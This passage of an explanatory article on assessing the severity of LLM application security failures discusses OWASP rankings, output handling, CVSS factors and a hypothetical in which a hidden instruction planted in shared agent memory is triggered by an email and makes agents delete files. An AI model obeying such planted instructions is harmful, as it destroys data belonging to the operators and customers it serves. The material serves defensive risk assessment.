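Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' rankings and the records agreed closely about the disclosure of sensitive information. They disagreed about misinformation, which finished seventh. It appears often in the records, but practitioners did not rank it highly.

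Improper output handling fell from fifth place to last. In the full ranking given by SC Media, it comes after misinformation, the exposure of hidden context and weaknesses in the indexes used for retrieval. This category includes applications that pass a model's output to a dangerous sink, as LangChain's calculator did. Severity suggests a higher rank, since about half of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws that Ma and colleagues studied, many of them of this kind, were rated critical.

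These findings are compatible. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the category fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe. OWASP widened the category this year to include cases such as programs that automatically fetch links when they display a reply.

Suppose the shop's assistant gives 200 customers a year the wrong returns deadline, and each error costs £20 to put right, for a total of £4,000. A code execution flaw with a 1% chance of a successful attack each year and a cost of £2 million per attack has an expected cost of £20,000 a year. In most years, the shop would count 200 deadline errors and no attacks. It should fix both problems, but it would be a mistake to fix the deadline first because of that count.

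The records also mix entries from vulnerability databases, which describe flaws that may have harmed thousands of people or nobody, with entries from harm databases, which describe events that happened. EchoLeak is one vulnerability record with no known victims, whereas a wrong answer that a newspaper reported may be one harm record with one victim. Adding them together is a reasonable way to see which kinds of problem recur, but the total gives little information about how bad each one was.

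### The factors that decide severity beyond depth

Two failures at the same depth can cause very different amounts of harm. Five factors account for much of the difference, and the CVSS 3.1 base score includes only some of them.

| Factor | Less severe | More severe | Part of the CVSS 3.1 base score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data or machine | The attacker's own order or sandbox | A stranger's medical file or a company's server | Partly, through the effects and scope |
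| Number of people affected | One customer | Every customer | No |
| The victim's involvement | The victim must click and approve | The victim does nothing unusual | Yes |
| Reversibility | The shop can cancel a refund | Nobody can take back a disclosed diagnosis | No |
| Persistence | The attacker's text disappears with the chat | It stays in the assistant's memory | No |

A severity rating can depend more on whose system or data is affected than on the technique used. Microsoft classifies model poisoning as low severity if the model affects only the attacker, and as critical if it makes decisions about other people. Likewise, a customer who runs a program in their own empty sandbox has less power over other people than someone who can read the shop's orders.

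The number of people affected depends on what the copies of an application share. If a thousand employees use separate assistants that fail for unrelated reasons, a company can deal with the failures one at a time, but if the assistants all read the same memory, one planted text can make them fail together. Matsuoka calls this correlated exposure. In Matsuoka's hypothetical example, a company uses the same agent on developers' laptops, on the servers that build its software and for cloud administration. A shared memory record contains a hidden instruction to delete files, and an ordinary-looking email later activates it.

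In that example, the damage depends on each agent's permissions. An agent that can only draft text cannot delete anything, though it may pass the instruction on, while one with cloud credentials can delete whatever those credentials cover. Both agents may use the same model and receive the same malicious text, so assessing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

CVSS lowers a score relatively little when an attack requires the victim to do something. For an easy network attack that fully discloses data, requiring a click lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5. How much the click reduces the actual risk depends on what the user is asked to do. Many people will open a link in an assistant's reply without thinking, but few will approve a clearly labelled payment to a stranger. An assessor can also reasonably treat a click as less of a safeguard if the application trains its users to make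 it dozens of times a day.

Whether a failure can be reversed depends partly on how the system is designed. Deleting the shop's order records is a serious but temporary problem if the shop can restore them from last night's backup. If the agent's credentials also give access to the backups, the deletion may be permanent. Matsuoka therefore treats failed recovery as a separate condition for catastrophe, and recommends protecting recovery systems from the agents whose damage they are supposed to repair. Backups don't help against disclosure, since restoring a file does not remove the attacker's copy.

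A malicious instruction can survive a repair that seems complete. Replacing the model doesn't remove the instruction from the shared memory, and after the email that activated it is deleted, another email can still activate it. A backup may also contain the instruction, in which case restoring the company's files restores the attack too. Before treating the incident as over, an operator has to find every place where the text could have survived, including tool descriptions, saved tasks and configuration files.

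For the shop, these factors distinguish the two failures that both score 7.5 under CVSS. An attack that takes the assistant offline affects every customer who wants help that afternoon, but they can telephone instead, and the harm mostly ends when the service returns. An attacker who copies every order has each customer's current address until that customer moves.
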